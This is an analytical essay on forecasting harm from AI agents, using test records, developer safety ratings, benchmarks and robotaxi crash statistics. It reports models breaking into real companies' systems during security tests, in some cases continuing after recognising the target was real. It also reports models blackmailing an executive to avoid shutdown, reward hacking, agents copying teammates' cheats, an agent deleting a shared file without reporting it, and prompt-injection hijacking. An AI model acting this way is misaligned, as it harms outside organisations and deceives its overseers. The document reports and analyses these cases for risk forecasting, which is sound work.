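Anthropic's account is unusually useful because it includes a denominator. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or 4.3 per 100,000, a model entered a real organisation's systems without permission. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so counting them as one incident gives three incidents, or 2.1 per 100,000 runs.

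Both figures come from security tests rather than ordinary use. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which the task is to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had also turned off safeguards that it says would have blocked this behaviour in its public products. Even as test rates, the figures may be too low, because some of the runs counted may have had no working internet connection. If only 10,000 runs had one, the rate where a break-in was possible would be 60 per 100,000.

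The models' conduct after reaching real systems is more informative than how often they reached them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

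This last model was the newest of the three. Anthropic finds the pattern cautiously encouraging but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish it. The models also faced different situations, so we don't know whether the internal model would have stopped in Opus 4.7's place.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords for one system and found working credentials for two others in a public repository. Google says Gemini stopped each time it recognised that it had entered a real company's system. Meta gave fewer details. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Neither company's published account includes the number of test runs, so we can't calculate rates to compare with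 Anthropic's.

The forecaster can at least conclude that models from several developers will attack real systems when their task is to attack something and they think the targets are fictional. A firm using agents to test its own security should take that risk seriously whichever developer it chooses. The same evidence should move the estimate much less for a firm that wants an agent to pay invoices.

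### An experiment on sixteen models

Experiments can show how a class of systems behaves in situations that seldom arise in use. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

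Some models attempted blackmail far less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, so the researchers adapted it for them. In the adapted version, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The problem was not confined to one developer, but an average over all 16 models would describe few of them well.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment was artificial. They had left the model few options besides blackmail and failure, and had placed the compromising information where the model would notice it. They knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it said it believed the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. This makes the result hard to dismiss as play-acting, although a model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable.

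Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming by AI models with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, and argued that both fields relied on striking anecdotes, described behaviour in overly human terms and often lacked proper controls. The blackmail study reports rates over many runs, which addresses part of the criticism, but it doesn't show what "blackmail" in a contrived story implies about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

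For forecasting, the main difficulty is again exposure:

harm rate = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

The experiment estimates how often a model resorts to blackmail in a particular situation, but not how often that situation arises. If a comparable situation arises once in 10 million tasks, a model that resorts to blackmail in 80% of such situations will do so about once in 12.5 million tasks. If it arises once in 10,000 tasks, the same model will do so about once in 12,500. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth, but reading the 80% as a risk per task would greatly overstate the risk in either case. The result is more useful for deciding which situations to keep an agent out of. For example, a firm could avoid giving an agent both access to private correspondence and the ability to send messages without approval.

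### Where class estimates go wrong

A class is too broad when its members differ greatly in how often they cause the harm being forecast. The simplest check is to split the class, for instance into agents that need approval for payments and agents that don't, and compare the rates of harm. If the rates are similar, the forecaster can keep the class whole and benefit from the larger sample. If one half has ten times the rate of the other, the combined average will mislead most users, and the forecaster should use the half that resembles the new system.

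Another error is to rely on a class of weaker systems. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that in construction, the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent, but predicts that this will happen in very few cases. AI forecasters can't assume the same, because new systems quickly surpass the earlier ones used as precedents. UK AISI and CAISI measured how far models got through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3, released a month later by a different company, reached step 17, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

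An older model may have a clean record on break-ins because it couldn't carry one out. Its record is then no evidence of how often a more capable model would try, and almost none of how often it would succeed. A forecaster should therefore leave out past systems that weren't capable of the harm. Older models' records can also overstate the risk, if newer models are better at recognising when they should stop.

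The break-ins of 2026 illustrate a third error, counting related events as independent. Anthropic and Google each reported intrusions at three organisations, and Meta and OpenAI each reported at least one during similar tests, which adds up to at least eight. But the same company, Irregular, ran the test environments for all four developers. Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures referred to one underlying issue, originating in a single test scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents." Different developers' models had attacked the same real website because it shared a name with a fictional company, so some of the reported victims may be the same organisation.

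Irregular stood to benefit from the smaller count. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents involved different scenarios. All three had an open internet connection, but not all of them involved the mistaken company name.

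Statisticians have a formula for cases between these extremes. If n events have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent events:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Eight events count as eight independent observations if the correlation between them is 0, as one if it is 1, and as about 1.8 if it is 0.5. Nobody knows the right value here, and it depends on the forecast. For someone estimating how often test environments fail, the eight intrusions are close to a single observation about Irregular. For someone estimating how models behave after such a failure, they count for more, because different models made their own choices and some stopped while others didn't. The correlation is still well above zero, because the models were doing the same kind of exercise and, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*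 (Constantin, 2026), at least Anthropic's and OpenAI's had been told that they were in a simulation.

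## How much a developer's reputation says about its next system

A starting estimate based on agents with similar permissions doesn't account for who built this one. The agent's developer has a poor reputation, and in the invented figures given earlier, the developer's previous agents caused four times as many harm events per task as comparable agents did. Few real buyers have a count like that; they have an impression of the company, which mixes several kinds of evidence that should be treated differently.

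The behaviour of past models is the most useful part of a developer's reputation, because it is effectively a harm rate. A company's candour about incidents matters because it affects how far anyone can trust the count. Anthropic searched its own tests for break-ins and published the results, whereas Google confirmed its break-ins only after a newspaper had reported them. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they have admitted therefore penalises those that look for incidents. So the firm should treat its developer's two faults differently. The deleted files raise the risk estimate directly. The developer's slowness to admit the deletions suggests that there were more than the public knows about, which raises the estimate further by an amount nobody can measure.

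A company sets out in its published policies what it intends to do, such as testing each model for dangerous abilities before release. Its record of keeping or breaking earlier commitments shows how far the current ones can be trusted. Outside ratings combine the policies and the record with the raters' own judgement, and a busy buyer may see only the rating.

### Why a company's name might predict its next model

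Two models from one developer usually have much in common, including training data, training methods, the staff who chose both, and the safeguards around the finished product. Customers can't inspect most of these, so they might judge a new model by the developer's reputation instead.

Anthropic's experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* shows how much one hidden choice by a developer can matter. Anthropic says that it normally puts significant effort into preventing and detecting reward hacking during training, in which a model cheats to satisfy an automatic check without doing the intended task. For the experiment, it trained a large model on many of its real training tasks that were open to cheating, as a plausible picture of a training run without that effort. The model learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour generalised beyond cheating. A buyer who knew which developers take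 such precautions would have good grounds for a forecast, but the experiment involved only one company, so it doesn't show how much developers differ.

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on the numbers alone. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The transfer generally failed when the two models were built on different base models.

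Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, so a fault could survive in a product line even if nobody can find it in the training data. Starting from a new base model would prevent faults from passing on in this way. Two companies that build on the same open-weight base could also inherit the same fault. A forecaster therefore needs to know which base model a product is built on, as well as which company sells it.

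Money gives a company a reason to protect a good name. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out the conditions in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). Where customers can't judge quality before they buy, a trusted seller can charge more than its costs. It could secretly cut quality and pocket the saving, but it would lose that extra income once customers found out. In their basic model customers do find out. If we allow for the possibility that they don't, honesty pays when

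chance of discovery × yearly premium / interest rate > one-off saving

Suppose that customers' trust is worth $50 million a year to a developer, the interest rate is 10%, and skipping some safety work would save $100 million. Future trust is then worth $500 million today, so a developer that expects customers to find out will do the work. If the chance of discovery is only one in ten, the expected loss is $50 million, which is less than the developer would save by skipping the work.

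By this reasoning, reputation should predict best where customers notice the harm and know whose product caused it, as when an agent deletes their files. If an agent fakes a test result, its developer may never lose a customer over it. The incentive to protect a reputation is also weaker for a company that cares more about winning a race this year than about its income in ten years, since impatience has the same effect as a high interest rate.

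### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, choosing their own weights. The Institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

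Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, on a scale where an A is 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta received a D+ (1.32), and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI had dropped from a C+ to a C, but missed the higher grade by only 0.02 points.

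Grades like these could mislead a forecaster because many of the indicators cover documents and procedures. Ten of the 37 concern information sharing, more than any other area, and another eight concern safety frameworks and governance. A company can publish an excellent framework and then release a badly behaved model. The Future of Life Institute similarly found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their conduct, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice."

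Developers also change their policies. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain red lines. Some of the companies now make the pledge depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reads this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. For a forecaster, it means that the policy in force when a company starts training a model may be gone by the time the company releases it.

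The four companies that weakened their pledges hold the top four places in the index, which is less surprising given that a company that never promised to pause has no such promise to break. Counting broken promises can therefore favour companies that made no promises, just as counting admitted incidents can favour companies that don't admit any.

Another possible weakness is the halo effect, in which one good trait influences a rater's view of the rest. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character agreed too closely to be believable. In the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six areas. This may be because a well-run company does everything better, or because experts who admire a company's research grade its governance more generously. Readers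 can't tell which from the grades, since the same seven people awarded all of them.

The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment about two weeks before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then, models from Anthropic and Google had also broken into other organisations' systems, though the public didn't know it. Meta later disclosed a break-in too, so the four top-graded companies are also the only four whose models are known to have done this. This doesn't justify reversing the ranking, because all four used Irregular's test environments, and companies that run fewer dangerous tests or examine them less closely would have fewer break-ins to report.

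One of the Institute's written comments on OpenAI was more useful than the company's letter grade. It advised OpenAI to evaluate a model's risks before broad internal use "rather than after," and in July an internal research model did most of the attacking. The reviewers made more than twenty recommendations to the nine companies, so one apt warning is weak evidence of foresight. Still, a firm that reads the comments will learn which failures to ask about, which it can't learn from a letter grade.

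### Grades against measured behaviour

The obvious way to check a company's rating is to compare it with how the company's models then behaved. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

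*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward-hacking benchmark that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

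| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The figures for OpenAI and the two Gemini 4 models come from the tracker itself, and those for the other models come from Faisal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures as Faisal for all of those other models except Claude Opus 5, which it doesn't mention.

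All nine models came out after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, so we can treat its grades as forecasts, although they weren't offered as forecasts. To measure how well they discriminate, we can compare every pair of models from different developers. The model from the higher-graded developer cheated less in 21 of 29 pairs (72%), whereas guessing would be right about half the time. In six of the other eight pairs, an OpenAI model cheated less than an Anthropic one. The pairs involve only four companies, so this result is much less secure than one from 29 independent comparisons would be. We can't check calibration, because a grade such as C+ doesn't correspond to any predicted rate of cheating.

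This comparison is partly circular, because the Institute's evidence included benchmark results. Its comments praise Alibaba Cloud's performance on benchmarks and criticise Mistral's. If a grade partly reflects how a company's earlier models did in tests, its success would be weaker evidence about policies and governance. The test results probably count most in the area called Current Harms. Leaving that area out and averaging the other five equally doesn't change the order of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, or the 72%. Circularity therefore doesn't explain much of the agreement, unless test results also influenced the other five grades.

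Developers rank differently depending on which harm is measured. Fakti.bg reports that in Gray Swan's test of agent hijacking, usually called prompt injection, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Those rates are among the lowest in the test, although another Google model had the highest known rate of cheating. Attackers succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the chipmaker Nvidia. The Institute doesn't grade either company, so a buyer relying on the index would have had no warning about the two worst performers.

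These are the chances of at least one success within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, 94.3% would mean about 17% per attempt, and 2.3% would mean about 0.2%. Google's position also changed quickly. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in March. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time, which would give about a 74% chance of at least one success over 15 independent attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so the fall from 74% to 2.3% is not an exact measure of progress. But a firm that judged Google in March to be the developer most open to hijacking would have been badly wrong about the models Google released that autumn.

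Z.ai is a similar case. The Institute gave it a D-, with an F for governance, yet none of CAISI's 31 public attacks hijacked its GLM-5.2 model. The quality of a developer's paperwork may have little to do with how well its models resist hijacking.

The tracker's results on chemical and biological misuse fit the index better, at least for the few models whose figures appear on the tracker's front page. Attackers looking for help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards in 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. The biological misuse rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The rates for OpenAI's two models are closer to each other than to those for Google's, as one would expect if a developer applies similar safeguards across its models, but three models from two companies are too few to establish that.

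Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures misuse differently. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index, launched on 1 December, that combines five evaluations of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones of the same type. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would not get the top score. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, so its comparison has the same limitation as CAISI's tests of Chinese models.

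The Artificial Analysis index currently leaves out deception, sycophancy and malicious use of tools, so it is of little use to a firm worried about unauthorised payments. A developer with a deserved reputation for refusing dangerous requests might still sell an agent that deletes the files in the wrong folder.

None of these testers is completely independent of the companies it tests. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design Gray Swan's hijacking competition. Gray Swan also supported the Artificial Analysis project, and Nvidia is a partner of both. However, the results don't appear to favour the companies involved. Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection,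 and Google, which isn't among the competition's named collaborators, has since done very well on it.

### Differences between developers and within them

If all of a company's models behaved alike, its name would be nearly as good as a test. If they differed as much from one another as from competitors' models, the name would be useless. We can find out where the truth lies by splitting the variation among models into a part between developers and a part within them:

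share between developers = variation among the developers' averages / total variation

Gray Swan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation in cheating rates lies between developers, though the calculation is not Gray Swan's own. It covers the eight models whose developers have at least two in the table, which excludes xAI. Their cheating rates average 14.2%, and the squared differences from that average, a standard measure of variation, add up to 2,975. If we replace each model's rate with its developer's average (about 1% for OpenAI, 7% for Anthropic and 30% for Google), the total falls to 1,219. So 41% of the variation is between developers, and 59% is between models from the same developer.

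Even 41% overstates what the developer's name adds. If we assigned the eight rates at random to three imaginary companies with the same numbers of models, differences between the companies would account for about 29% of the variation on average. The result also depends heavily on one model. Without Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share between developers rises to 55%, and the share expected by chance rises to 33%.

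The answer also depends on what we count as a large difference. Cheating rates of 1% and 4% are only three percentage points apart, but a firm that gives its agent 10,000 opportunities to cheat would expect 100 cheats at 1% and 400 at 4%. If we treat every doubling as equally important, 78% of the variation is between developers. A forecaster choosing between agents that seldom misbehave should care more about this second figure, which gives considerable support to judging a model by its developer.

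Neither percentage is very reliable. Gray Swan tested 20 models for reward hacking, and news reports tend to mention the best and worst, so these eight are not a fair sample. The individual rates are also uncertain. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small gaps between the best models are meaningless.

Some of the variation within developers comes from improvement between generations. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, all far below the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In both families the newer models cheated less, so a forecast based on the older ones would have been too high. A developer's range may also include a small, cheap model and a large, expensive one that have little in common. A firm that can't test the model it means to buy should at least judge it by one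 of similar size from the same generation.

### From a benchmark to harm in use

This comparison has so far covered only behaviour in tests. As with the blackmail experiment, estimating a harm rate from a cheating rate would require knowing how often ordinary work offers the chance to cheat and how often cheating does damage.

Another test can produce a very different number. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts when METR tested it on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. Anthropic's newer models cheated in 4.1% to 14.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test. Both the models and the tasks changed, so we can't say how much of the gap each explains. Still, someone who knew only METR's result would have a very different opinion of Anthropic from someone who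 knew only Gray Swan's.

An agent's conduct also depends on what it sees other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions.

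In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer's low score on a test of single agents may therefore be a poor predictor of how its agents will behave when a firm uses hundreds of them on shared work. The attack on Hugging Face showed a similar pattern of recruitment, and it involved a developer whose models later had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test.

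Good grades also don't rule out trouble in more realistic settings. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in which agents running on models from the two highest-graded companies took unauthorised actions online. This was still an evaluation, but such actions are closer to what a firm fears than a faked test score is.

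User complaints give some idea of which benchmark matters. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and uses a language model to sort them. Only 217 (6.0%) involve reward hacking, while 622 (17.2%) involve destructive actions and 237 (6.6%) involve unauthorised access. About 3% describe harm that was severe, meaning critical or irreversible.

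Nobody has verified these reports, and we can't calculate a harm rate from them without knowing how much people used the systems. Users are also far more likely to notice a missing folder than a cheat that passed its check, so reward hacking may be much more common than its share of the reports. The firm in our example is worried about unwanted deletions and payments, so it should give more weight to how a developer's models behave when they have permission to delete things than to a general score for cheating. Gray Swan publishes separate results for each environment, so the firm can start with those most like its own.

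## Estimating risk from a system's own record

Evidence about other models from the same developer is a substitute for evidence about the agent itself. The firm already has some direct evidence, since the agent has done 400 tasks without a harm event. To forecast risk from this record, the firm needs to know how dangerous the agent could be and still complete the trial without a harm event.

If each task has the same chance p of causing a harm event, independently of the others, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance falls to 5%, and treat any higher rate as implausible:

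(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the upper limit for the firm's agent is 3/400, or 7.5 harm events per 1,000 tasks. That is six times the rate of the developer's earlier agents, so the trial can't rule out that the new agent is much worse.

Even a long clean record does not rule out many future harm events. A clean record over 30,000 tasks is compatible with a rate of one harm event per 10,000 tasks, which would produce 1,000 harm events if customers then gave the agent 10 million tasks. One harm event in the record changes the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two change it to 6.3. A single event in 30,000 tasks therefore raises the upper limit only from 1 to about 1.6 per 10,000.

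A good agent can also fail a test that requires a clean record. The firm would need 10,000 clean tasks to show by this method that its agent is no worse than comparable agents, which cause 0.3 harm events per 1,000 tasks. But an agent exactly as safe as those would cause three harm events on average over that many tasks, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. An agent ten times safer would have a 74% chance.

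### The chance that a clean record continues

The rule of three gives a limit, whereas the firm wants to know how likely the next year is to be clean. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) answered a version of this question in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They began with a flat prior, which treats every possible failure rate as equally likely before any testing. They then weighted each rate by the chance that it would have produced the clean record, and averaged over all the rates. After t hours without a failure,

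chance of s more hours without a failure = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same formula, the firm's agent has a 29% chance of completing its next 1,000 tasks without a harm event, and a 2% chance of completing 20,000.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft flight controls, for which regulators wanted no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and a system tested for that long without failure would still have only an even chance of running another billion hours without one. They concluded that testing alone can't justify a claim that a system is that reliable.

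The flat prior is pessimistic because it gives serious weight to failure rates that no comparable system has ever had. The firm has better information about the likely rate. After the trial, it thought there was a 59% chance that its agent had the general rate of 0.3 per 1,000 and a 41% chance that it had the developer's earlier rate of 1.2. This makes the chance of 1,000 clean tasks 56%, almost twice what the flat prior gives. The two forecasts differ this much because the record is so short that most of the forecast comes from the reference class.

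Both calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones. If the trial tasks are easy, the firm learns little about how the system will handle hard ones. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently when they do.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

Driverless cars have the best public record of any AI system, because their operators count miles as well as crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover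 that distance.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars had a death rate 20% lower than human drivers, it would take about 11 billion miles of driving to demonstrate the difference reliably. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance. They therefore doubted that test driving alone could establish safety before release. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so comparing injury rates would take far less driving.

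Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now driven nearly the first of those distances. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, so the company compares more frequent kinds of harm:

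| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. Three serious crashes is a small number, and a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 could produce it by chance. The real reduction could therefore be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

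Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules, including crashes that were someone else's fault. Its human benchmark comes from police records in the same counties, covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the benchmark for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, instead of 82% fewer.

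Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Human drivers behind the robotaxis probably caused many of those 88. The abstract of *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

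### What outsiders make of Waymo's figures

The IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, provides the main outside check on Waymo's safety. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS researchers read federal reports on automated vehicles to decide which crashes met that standard. According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), they kept only 22% of 736 crashes, and 64 of those they kept involved a Waymo with no human driver. If those 64 crashes were independent, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 59% and 75%, allowing for chance.

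ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million miles, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is good support for Waymo's claim, but it isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and filed the crash reports. The IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which don't have to publish their mileage. It warns that reading crash reports by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

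Critics mainly object to comparing Waymo with human drivers as a group. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that this group includes distracted people in old cars, so Waymo's advantage may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking, which an ordinary new car can also have. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The figures are good evidence that replacing an average driver with a Waymo reduces injuries, but much weaker evidence that replacing a careful driver in a new car would do the same.

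Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that totals like Waymo's can serve as publicity and make unusual failures look unimportant. Raw crash counts, however, can overstate the danger. Infobae also cites 797 crashes that Waymo reported to the government in six months, but the reporting rules count any physical contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the company's reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

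Events since June support Koopman's concern about unusual failures. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 9 November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that might illegally pass stopped school buses. Waymo had issued a software fix in late 2025, but most of the violations came after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations for these violations since March 2026. Passing a stopped school bus seldom causes a crash, so crash statistics could look excellent even if the cars kept doing it.

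Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, so it also leaves freeway risk unmeasured. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which Waymo's cars mishandled closed freeway lanes. None caused a collision or injury, according to the company, but California's motor vehicle department called its freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety," and Waymo suspended freeway trips. A forecaster who applied the 95% reduction to freeways would have relied on hundreds of millions of miles driven on surface streets.

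### How Cruise lost its record

One event can destroy the value of a good record, as happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023, Cruise reported that its collision rate over its first million driverless miles was 65% below that of human ride-hail drivers. On 2 October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

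California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state said Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging, which the company disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise employees had played officials a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had kept some officials from seeing it. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

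The number of crashes alone doesn't explain such a collapse. Human drivers in San Francisco have 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, according to Waymo's benchmark. Cruise had driven several million miles, so one such crash was no worse than the human rate. But the crash exposed a fault in how the software interpreted what had happened, and every car in the fleet ran that software. Cruise's conduct afterwards also gave outsiders reason to doubt its other reports.

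The earlier record was also too short to support much confidence about severe harm. By the rule of three, a million miles without a death can't rule out a death rate 275 times as high as that of human drivers.

### Forecasting failures that testing hasn't produced

Language models answer so many queries that even a very rare failure will happen somewhere. A developer that has tested a thousand queries without a harmful answer wants to know what to expect from a million, and the rule of three gives only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to get more information from each test.

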